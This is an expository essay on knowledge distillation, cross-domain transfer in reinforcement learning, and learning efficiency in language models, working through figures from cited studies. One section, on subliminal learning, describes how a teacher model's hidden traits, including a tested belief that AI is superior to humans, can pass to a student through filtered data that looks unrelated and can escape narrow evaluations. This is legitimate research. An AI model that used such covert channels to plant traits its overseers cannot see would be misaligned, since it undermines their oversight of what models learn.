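For classification, there is a simple limit on how much better or worse than its teacher a student can be. Whenever the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree. The student's error rate is therefore at most the teacher's error rate plus the rate at which they disagree. The same argument works with the roles swapped, so

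|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ disagreement rate

where all three rates refer to the target domain, the one in which the student will work.

If a teacher is wrong on 20% of target cases and its student disagrees with it on 5%, the student's error rate must be between 15% and 25%. Out of 1,000 cases, the teacher gets 200 wrong and the student gives a different answer on 50. The student makes 150 errors if it corrects the teacher on all 50, and 250 if the teacher was right on all 50.

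Running both models on unlabelled inputs from the target domain is enough to measure how often they disagree, but measuring the teacher's 20% error rate requires correct labels. The limit also implies that a student that never disagrees with this teacher will be wrong exactly 20% of the time. To reach 10%, the student must disagree with the teacher on at least 10% of cases, and it needs another source of information to determine which ones.

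### The domain-adaptation bound

If nobody has labels in the target domain, the teacher's error there is unknown. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit for it. They considered classifiers with two possible answers and proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a given class H satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½d + 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) + λ

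- Source error is how often the classifier is wrong in the domain it comes from.
- The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate in the source domain and at some rate in the target domain. Half of d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair, estimated from unlabelled samples.
- The square-root term allows for error in that estimate. Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, and v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are.
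- λ is the lowest total error, adding both domains together, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

If the source error is 5%, ½d is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%, ignoring the sampling term.

The proof compares any classifier h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. In the target domain, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate differs from their disagreement rate in the source domain by at most ½d. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in the two domains.

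λ is the hardest term to deal with because measuring it takes target labels. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of adapting a spam filter to a new user. Suppose two users receive identical mail, 30% of it newsletters, and only one of them considers newsletters spam. The inputs don't differ at all, so d is zero. But any filter must be wrong about each newsletter for one of the two users, so λ is at least 30%. A filter that is perfect for one user is wrong on 30% of the other's mail, and no quantity of unlabelled mail would reveal the problem.

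The bound is too loose to predict the error of a modern network. With 10,000 examples per domain, δ = 0.05 and a VC dimension of only 10, the sampling term is already about 57%. For a network with billions of weights, the total would exceed 100%, so the bound would not rule out any error rate. It is more useful as a list of possible sources of error.

### A video model that taught a music service

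In *Zero-shot Cross-domain Knowledge Distillation*, Ranganathan, Khani and colleagues (2025) used YouTube's large video-ranking model to teach two recommendation rankers for YouTube Music, one for the homepage and one for the radio feature. The music rankers had about a hundredth as much training data as the teacher and were 150 and 300 times smaller. The researchers ran the teacher on records from the music service without retraining it on music data. They used default values for the input features that the service did not provide (up to 40% of the total), then added the teacher's predictions to the rankers' training data.

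The students also trained on music listeners' actual behavior, so they had labels from their own domain. They predicted the teacher's outputs through separate output units, which kept differences between the services, such as click rates, from distorting the main predictions.

| Homepage ranker | Without distillation | Video teacher | With distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks (AUC, %) | 79.34 | 75.40 | 79.55 |
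| Length of listening (R²) | 0.312 | 0.267 | 0.320 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above an unclicked one, and R² is the share of the variation in listening that the model explains. The teacher was worse at both tasks than an undistilled music ranker, yet it improved the student. This is compatible with the disagreement limit, since the separate outputs let the student's main predictions differ from the teacher's.

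The benefit probably came through features that several tasks share. The homepage ranker's AUC also rose from 76.06% to 76.22% on predicting music discovery, a task the engineers had not distilled. The radio ranker shared no task with the teacher, so the engineers also trained it to predict the teacher's estimate of whether someone would go on to watch more videos. They never used that prediction in the service, but the ranker's AUC on its own engagement task rose from 90.30% to 91.38%.

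In two-week live tests, an engagement measure rose by 0.58% on the homepage and 0.70% on the radio, and a music discovery measure rose by 1.12% and 2.13%, respectively. Engagement with new releases rose by 11.39% on the homepage but only 0.96% on the radio. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the effect on new releases to the teacher's data, in which new items appear much more often. If so, some of the gain came from knowing more about the same items rather than from a skill that carries over to unfamiliar ones. They had not yet tried replacing the teacher's predictions with random noise, which would show how much of the benefit came simply from giving the student an extra task.

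### A language model that taught a small recommender

The video teacher and its music students were all recommendation models, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of Committee*, used a language model as the teacher. They distilled T5, which has 76 million parameters, into a recommender with 2 million to predict ratings in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. T5 read film titles and other details as text, whereas the student used categories such as user and film IDs.

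With the best distillation method, the student's mean squared error fell from 0.8760 to 0.8546. The best teacher, a recommender with 4 million parameters, had an error of 0.8210, so the share of the gap that T5 closed was

(0.8760 − 0.8546) / (0.8760 − 0.8210) = 38.9%

Small trainable modules translated between the student's internal representations and those of each teacher. With the 4-million-parameter recommender as its only teacher, the student closed 73.1% of the gap to the best teacher (not to T5). With both the recommender and T5 as teachers, it closed 114.2%, compared with 93.3% for a pair of recommenders, so T5 did contribute something.

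Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on MovieLens before distilling it, so a lack of training on film ratings cannot explain why T5 was the weaker teacher. Differences in size, architecture and input are more likely reasons.

Liu and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model of images and text, as a teacher without training it on the target images. When a student copied CLIP's output probabilities, its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 97.71% to 97.59%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, CLIP was a slightly better teacher than a large image classifier fine-tuned on that dataset (92.41% against 92.27% with the best method). These differences are tiny, and they did no significance tests.

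### Subliminal learning

So far the training data has had an obvious connection to the student's task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
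2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers train a student, usually a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student trained through a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to fixed weights, named the cat 87% of the time. A student whose weights were all trainable named it only 3% of the time.

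Skills can also transfer this way, at least in small networks. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports an experiment repeated with 100 random seeds. The teacher has ten outputs for the handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning, and it learns to classify digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match only the three extra outputs, on images of pure noise. It then classifies real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, where chance would give about 10%. Its training images included no digits, which goes further than leaving out the 3s, as Hinton and colleagues did.

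### Why the starting weights matter

In a toy model with two weights, a and b, a trait depends on a, and an unrelated output equals a + b. Training the teacher in the trait raises a by 0.1, so the unrelated output also rises by 0.1. When a student with the same starting weights learns to match that output, gradient descent raises a and b by 0.05 each, so the student acquires half the trait. In a model with different starting weights, the unrelated output might be b − a. Matching the same rise would then lower a by 0.05 and push the student away from the trait.

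The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in outputs on the student's training data. With a squared-error loss, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student cannot begin by moving away from the teacher, whatever the training data. It may not move towards the teacher either, since the overlap is zero if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student sees.

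Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights and covers a single small gradient step, whereas real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates still favoured the trait on 78% of steps, though only very slightly. When they removed the part of each update that pointed towards the trait, accuracy on digits fell to 10%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

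A shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment on many pairs of small language models, mostly from the Pythia family. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
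| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All four results are statistically significant, but the effect between unrelated models is usually small.

### How robust the effect is

Researchers disagree about which training settings produce subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it is a product of low-rank adapters, because it peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size and found instead that the effect was strongest in the smallest adapters and weakened steadily as they grew. Training all the weights could also transmit the teacher's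 preference, but it took orders of magnitude more data. Tang and colleagues likewise found transfer without adapters in a small Pythia model, so adapters seem to strengthen the effect rather than cause it.

The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model's chance of mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) as the student's training. With an empty system prompt, it was 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex trait, the belief that AI is superior to humans.

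A skill may also be harder to pass on through ordinary outputs than through outputs on random noise. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained image classifiers on digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students that started from the same clean model learned only from the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion. A very narrow network of a simpler design passed on about 40% of it, and wider versions passed on less.

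On-policy distillation gives the student more to learn from than training on number lists does. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the text had been screened for references to bears. The teacher's probabilities still included a value for the word "bear" at every position. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not disappear. Much of this effect may therefore be ordinary distillation of words that the filter removed from the text but not from the teacher's probabilities.

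Specialists that start from the same checkpoint as their student meet the conditions under which these effects are strongest. A mathematics specialist could therefore pass on habits unrelated to mathematics, and testing the student only on mathematics would not reveal them. However, the language-model experiments mostly involve simple preferences, so they are weak evidence that a difficult skill such as programming could spread through unrelated text.

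## Whether training in one domain improves others

Premise 2 is that training in some domains helps in others. Most direct tests of it use reinforcement learning, which makes transfer easier to identify because no teacher can pass on skills from other domains.

### How to read a transfer table

To measure transfer, researchers train separate copies of one model, each in a single domain, and test every copy in every domain. The results form a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal shows how much each copy improved in the domain it was trained in, and the off-diagonal entries show transfer.

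In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in code, or in a mixture of other subjects that they call knowledge-intensive. The knowledge tests covered medicine, law, finance and fact checking. The table below shows the changes from the starting model in percentage points, calculated from their published scores with every benchmark in a column weighted equally.

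| Trained on | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Knowledge tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The entry for mathematics training and code tests is 1.8 points of transfer, the gain in average score across seven code benchmarks. The starting model averaged 21.3, with scores of 17.5, 2.4, 0.0, 65.2, 11.2, 47.4 and 5.2. The copy trained on mathematics averaged 23.1, with scores of 20.3, 3.4, 1.3, 68.9, 10.9, 51.4 and 5.5 on the same benchmarks.

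Training in one domain improved scores in another in only two of the six cross-domain pairings. Training on mathematics improved code scores, but not the reverse. Training on knowledge questions even lowered scores on the knowledge tests, although the model got much better at its training questions. This may be because law, medicine and finance have too little in common to count as one domain.

The smaller entries depend on how the benchmarks are averaged. Code training raised the score on one large code benchmark from 11.2% to 25.3% and lowered the score on a small one from 65.2% to 53.0%. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of problems, and with this weighting code training produced a statistically significant gain in code. None of the three copies made a significant gain on the other two domains combined.

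The losses outside mathematics grew with training. In a longer run on mathematics, the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere after 100 steps, and had gained 5.3 and lost 1.4 after 1,000 steps. A different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues count this as the same result because the difference between the change in mathematics and the change elsewhere is about five points for both models. But premise 2 is about whether scores outside the training domain rise, and Llama-3.2-3B's did.

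### Gains from learning how to answer

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 publicly released models with the models they were trained from. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points in others. Models trained only on code seemed to be an exception, gaining 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics, which would be strong transfer.

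However, those two averages cover three models, and one of them supplies most of the gain. Before reinforcement learning, that 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 0.5% of the problems in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 67.3%. The larger model could almost certainly write simple Python, but it probably failed to give its answers in a form that the test could score until reinforcement learning corrected this. Learning the expected answer format will make a model appear to improve in every domain.

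This problem affects much of the evidence on transfer, especially when the starting model has not been trained to follow instructions. A better baseline would be the starting model after brief training on the answer format alone.

### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six domains. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems each from mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose readily after training in other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved substantially only after training in the same domain.

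Their explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Practice in almost any domain could then bring those abilities out. Logic puzzles were less common, so the model had to learn them. One puzzle test fits this well. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0% and 0.6% on newly generated zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues. A model of the same size trained on all six domains scored 39.4%. (Scores near zero may again partly reflect answer format.)

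Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, and test difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Within mathematics and code, training in other domains raised scores on easy tests, but much less on harder ones such as AIME and LiveCodeBench. Scores barely rose on the tests where they started lowest, including a logic test and a simulation test. An easy test in an unfamiliar domain would help to distinguish the effect of difficulty from that of pretraining exposure.

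The way they chose results also makes transfer look somewhat stronger. They tested each model every ten steps on all 13 tasks and reported the version with the best average, which tends to select versions that happened to do well outside the training domain. Each test used at most 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

The difficulty of the training problems matters too. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model mainly on harder mathematics problems instead of the full range, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Scores on harder programming problems barely changed, and the score on one of two table tests rose by 3.5 points. Any single result for transfer from mathematics to code therefore depends on which mathematics and programming problems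 were used.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most relevant comparison for distillation in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by offline distillation, imitating the text of correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

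| Average score (%) | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

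Reinforcement learning gained 9.5 points on other reasoning and imitation gained less than one when ACPBench, a test of planning, is excluded. Both methods seem to transfer when it is included, but the starting model scored only 10.7% on it in Huan and colleagues' study, compared with 54.3% in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. The low score probably reflects how Huan and colleagues ran the test.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the relative gain outside mathematics by the relative gain in mathematics. This index can mislead when starting scores or mathematics gains are small. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions without extended thinking, improved in mathematics only from 27.7% to 32.3%. Its index for other reasoning was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning, even though it scored lower in both mathematics and other reasoning.

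Answer format probably also contributes to the apparent severe forgetting in the last row of the table. One of the four tests, HaluEval, asks for a yes or no. Imitation lowered the score from 35.7% to 2.3%, whereas a model that had forgotten everything could get about half the questions right by guessing. Nearly all of the imitation-trained model's answers must therefore have been unusable or systematically wrong. This makes the model worse for anyone using it, but it does not show that the underlying knowledge is gone, and a little further training might fix the problem.

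### Two models, the same mathematics problems

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reused this collection of problems in its comparison of Qwen3 and Gemma-3, mentioned earlier. After reinforcement learning, the scores of Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B moved in opposite directions on 8 of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Change in points | Qwen3 | Gemma-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | +12.1 | +2.2 |
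| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Tool use | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to answer questions at all. Gemma also gained little in mathematics, which left less to transfer. The comparison is good evidence that one model's results do not predict another's, but it does not show why.

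The later study also partly repeats the earlier experiment, but its results on forgetting differ. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on IFEval from 69.2% to 70.0% and on HaluEval from 35.7% to 40.7%. In the later study, it lowered both scores, from 66.2% to 59.6% on IFEval and from 35.8% to 29.1% on HaluEval. Imitation still did more damage, lowering Qwen's scores on 10 of the 14 outside benchmarks and Gemma's on all 14. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than imitation, but it doesn't reliably leave other skills intact.

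When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics problems, Qwen scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. Unlike in Hu and colleagues' table, code seems to have helped mathematics, although each figure comes from a single training run.

### Elicitation, habits and overwriting

Researchers explain these results in three main ways. The first is elicitation, in which training makes a model more likely to use abilities it acquired in pretraining. If this is right, gains should appear mostly in familiar domains, and even uninformative training should produce some gains. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics after receiving random or incorrect rewards. The effect was much weaker in other model families, which could also help explain why Qwen and Gemma diverged.

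Elicitation also predicts that the starting model could solve the same problems if it had enough attempts. Researchers test this with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, mathematics training raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5% with one attempt, but lowered it from 90.0% to 83.3% with 1,024. The trained model was more reliable without being able to solve more problems. (The drop comes from just two questions, which the starting model answered correctly three times and once in 1,024 attempts, so it could easily be chance.)

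Other results fit less well. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that Qwen rarely solved, the same mathematics training raised Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues' models solved zebra puzzles that their starting models missed even after many attempts. Those puzzles were newly generated, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Memorisation is harder to rule out for AIME 2024, whose questions and answers were public before Qwen3 appeared. Hu and colleagues removed overlaps between their training problems and their tests, but a model could still have seen test questions in pretraining.

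A second explanation is that training teaches general habits, such as checking a result or breaking a problem into steps. Transfer should then depend on whether the same habits are useful in both domains. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, taught models to write and run code while solving mathematics problems, and tested the models on three sets of science and general questions. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.7% without code execution and 38.7% when it had code execution but no training in using it. After training on mathematics alone, it averaged 53.2%. Knowing when to run a calculation plausibly helps in physics as well as in mathematics, although some of the test questions also require mathematics itself.

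Similarity between domains does not predict transfer very well. Hu and colleagues labelled the steps in a model's solutions as planning, calculating, checking and so on, then compared how often each kind occurred. Mathematics was closer to code (a divergence of 0.18) than to the knowledge tasks (0.29), yet in the table above, knowledge training helped with mathematics and code training did not. The shared habit is not simply thinking for longer, either. In Cheng and colleagues' single-domain runs, answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in code, logic and tabular tasks, while rewards rose.

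Habits learned in one domain can also hurt performance in another. In one tool-use problem, the task was to get five facts about axolotls. Before mathematics training, Qwen made a single correct request to the tool. After it, Qwen made the same request but then generated made-up further exchanges and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong.

The third explanation, for the losses, is overwriting. Training changes weights that other skills also use, so damage should grow with longer training and with training text that differs more from what the model would have written itself. The growing losses that Hu and colleagues found fit this. So does the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning, since Huan and colleagues found that imitation moved the model's predictions much further from the starting model's. The worst forgetting occurred when Gemma imitated solutions written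 by a Qwen model. Overwriting cannot explain why scores in other domains sometimes rise.

Elicitation and overwriting may be two results of one process. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* models each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Reinforcement learning favours the strategies that worked on the training problems and, in a simplified limiting case, drops the rest. On a new problem,

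chance of a valid strategy after training = P(favoured and valid) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities come from the starting model. Suppose that on some new problem the model uses algebra 20% of the time, works through every case 30% of the time and recalls a fact 50% of the time. Mathematics training favours the first two. If only algebra works on this problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 20% to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If only recalling the fact works, the chance falls from 50% to zero. Imitation is riskier in this model because only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated survive. If the teacher always used algebra, the student would stop working through cases as well, even though that method is valid.

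The model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot show whether training creates new ones. When the researchers compared 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training, 12.7% of the later answers used a method absent from the earlier ones. However, a method that Qwen used 5% of the time before training would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time, so many of these methods may not have been new.

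The results support a narrow version of premise 2. Training in one domain can improve others when the starting model already has much of the ability those domains require, and sometimes when a habit such as using a calculator is useful in both. Developers who want skill in an unfamiliar domain still mostly have to train for it. Mixing domains during training helps limit the damage to other skills. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on all six domains roughly matched or beat the single-domain models on their own tests.

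### What carries over to distillation

Offline distillation is a form of imitation, so Huan and colleagues' result applies to it most directly. The result suggests that copying a mathematics specialist's solutions improves the student's mathematics, does little for its other reasoning, and may disrupt how it answers everything else.

The evidence on on-policy distillation is mixed. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own text, which should keep it closer to its starting point. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student trained this way to apply a safety instruction kept its original score on a medical test and scored about four points higher than a student trained offline. Piskorz and colleagues found little such protection when they varied only the source of the text, so the benefit may depend on other settings.

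How the teacher was trained also matters. In *OPDArena* (2026), one student's accuracy outside the training domain fell by 0.7 points when its teacher had been trained by imitation, and rose by 0.8 points when its teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning. These changes are small, but they suggest that when a teacher has lost ability outside its training domain, its student can lose it too.

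Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found the same kind of inheritance on a larger scale. Students given only mathematics prompts approached the teacher's code scores when teacher and student came from the same base model. When the base models differed, code prompts worked much better than mathematics prompts. In one case, a teacher specialised in mathematics was worse at science than its student, and training lowered the student's science score whether the prompts were about mathematics or science.

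As with the MNIST threes, the teacher already had the skill, so this is not transfer. Training on mathematics prompts alone made the student more like the teacher overall. Any transfer between domains happened earlier, while the teacher was practising mathematics. Sending a specialist teacher prompts only from its own field is therefore not enough to keep its weaknesses out of the student. Li, Kong and colleagues found that changing the mix of teachers in MOPD improved some skills but worsened others.

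There is some evidence that learning several tasks together helps in distillation too. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports that a student with 1.7 billion parameters did better at mathematics after learning from four task-specific teachers than after learning from the mathematics teacher alone. A stricter test would use a mathematics specialist that is no better at code than its student. If distilling from it still improved the student's code, the teacher's own skill at code could not explain the improvement.

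## The difference between having skills and learning efficiently

Premise 3 is that gains from distillation and transfer make later learning, or AI research, more productive. For learning, this means a model with more skills should need less data to learn another. That is hard to check because a model can appear to learn a new task quickly when it already has some of the skills the task requires.

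### Two learning curves

Suppose a model's score on a new task is 100 × D/(D + 4,000), where D is the number of examples it has effectively learned from. For the original model, D is n, the number of examples it has seen. One new version has related skills worth 4,000 examples, so its D is n + 4,000. Another has no related skills but learns four times as much from each example, so its D is 4n.

| Examples seen | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
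| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 80 |
| Version with a head start | 50 | 56 | 67 | 80 | 83 |
| Faster learner | 0 | 50 | 80 | 92 | 94 |

The version with a head start and the original model both need 12,000 examples to get from 50 to 80, while the faster learner needs 3,000. The version with a head start still has the highest score after 1,000 examples and needs no examples to reach 50, so either of those measures would wrongly suggest that it learns fastest.

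Comparing the points gained is also misleading. The version with a head start gains 6 points from its first 1,000 examples and the original gains 20, although they learn equally well. When two models start from different scores, a fair test compares how many examples each needs to get from the same lower score to the same higher one.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the value of pretraining in units of data. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to match a pretrained model of the same size. As long as Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

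D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is 9.68 and N^β is 774. Multiplying these two values together and then by 19,000 gives about 142 million characters, or 475 times the Python that the model saw. The paper's graph shows a factor of about 1,000 at this point, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two, but the constants reproduce the paper's estimate for a model the size of GPT-3 to within a few per cent.

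With ten times as much Python, D_T rises only to 215 million characters, or 72 times the amount seen. Pretraining helps most when target data are scarce because a model with plenty of Python could learn much of what it learns in pretraining, such as how names and comments work, from the Python itself.

The exponent α also shows whether pretraining gave the models a head start or made them learn faster. If α were 0, D_T would be the same however much Python the model saw, so pretraining would give only a head start. If α were 1, pretraining would multiply the value of every character equally. α is 0.18, so doubling the Python from 300,000 to 600,000 characters raises D_T from 142 to 161 million. The second 300,000 characters therefore help a pretrained model as much as about 19 million, or 64 times as many, would help a model trained from scratch. So pretraining did make the models learn Python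 faster, but this advantage shrinks as the amount of Python grows. When the Python is doubled from 3 million characters, the factor is about 11.

This is good evidence for premise 3, but it concerns one target, and the benefit depended on what the model had learned before. When code in other programming languages replaced half of the pretraining text, D_T in the 40-million-parameter example rose from 142 million to about 545 million characters. Pretraining could also do harm, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call ossification: when Python data was abundant, small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch.

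Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked at five targets and fitted a different formula for the loss:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. More pretraining shrinks the term A × p^−α but does not change G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. This gap ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for biographies set in an invented universe. If a task has a large gap, a developer soon gets more from collecting examples of the task than from pretraining longer on general text.

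### Recent measurements

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. The agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and get feedback on what they submit. Their weights stay fixed, so any learning takes place in the model's context (the text it is currently working with) and in the files it keeps. To compare generations of models, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which first attempts scored about the same, with an average near 7 out of 100. Learning speed, defined as the number of points gained in two hours, rose about eightfold between a model released in September 2025 and one released in April 2026. The fitted trend doubles roughly every three months.

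Agents might also improve just by making more attempts and keeping the best one. The researchers tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1, so the agent did use its experience.

It is less clear that newer models need less experience. Comparing models with the same first score removes the most obvious kind of head start, but models with quite different knowledge can get the same score near the bottom of the scale. An agent with more knowledge of signal processing may do no better on its first attempt at a gravitational-wave task, then make far better use of the first error message. The comparison also covers two hours rather than a fixed number of submissions, and some newer models submit more often in that time. The share of submissions that improved on the previous best also rose, which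 is better evidence of efficient learning.

Newer models have improved more consistently in capability than in token efficiency. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that they solve more tasks on all six benchmarks tested. On four of the six, they also use fewer tokens on the tasks they can solve.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) comes closer to testing whether improvement makes further improvement easier. A model with 4 billion parameters proposed short programs and predicted their outputs, and an interpreter supplied the correct outputs. The programs it got wrong became training data. Accuracy on a fresh exam roughly doubled. However, by the third generation, training on programs the improved model chose was only 2.1 points better than training on programs the original model chose, and the uncertainty interval included zero. The experiment therefore did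 not show that later improvements came more efficiently.

Meta-learning is training across many tasks so that a model gets better at learning new ones. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this by Lee and colleagues (2026). Before ordinary training, they trained a model on patterns produced by cellular automata, grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the sequence itself. Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on text, mathematics or code converge 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and it helped more than training on 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. The patterns contain no facts about language, so the speedup is unlikely to come from prior knowledge. The effect is modest, but it is the kind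 of effect that would support premise 3.

Better training methods can also reduce the need for data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. With ordinary training, the models soon overfitted, which means they fitted the training text more closely but got worse on new text. To counter this, they made the penalty on large weights up to 30 times stronger than usual, then averaged the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Each model probably picks up somewhat different patterns. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best version of this method.

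Distillation makes the ensemble's gains practical to use. A student distilled from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size. The student learned more than usual from the same text, but its developers had to train eight other models first.

### Patel's argument that progress came from data

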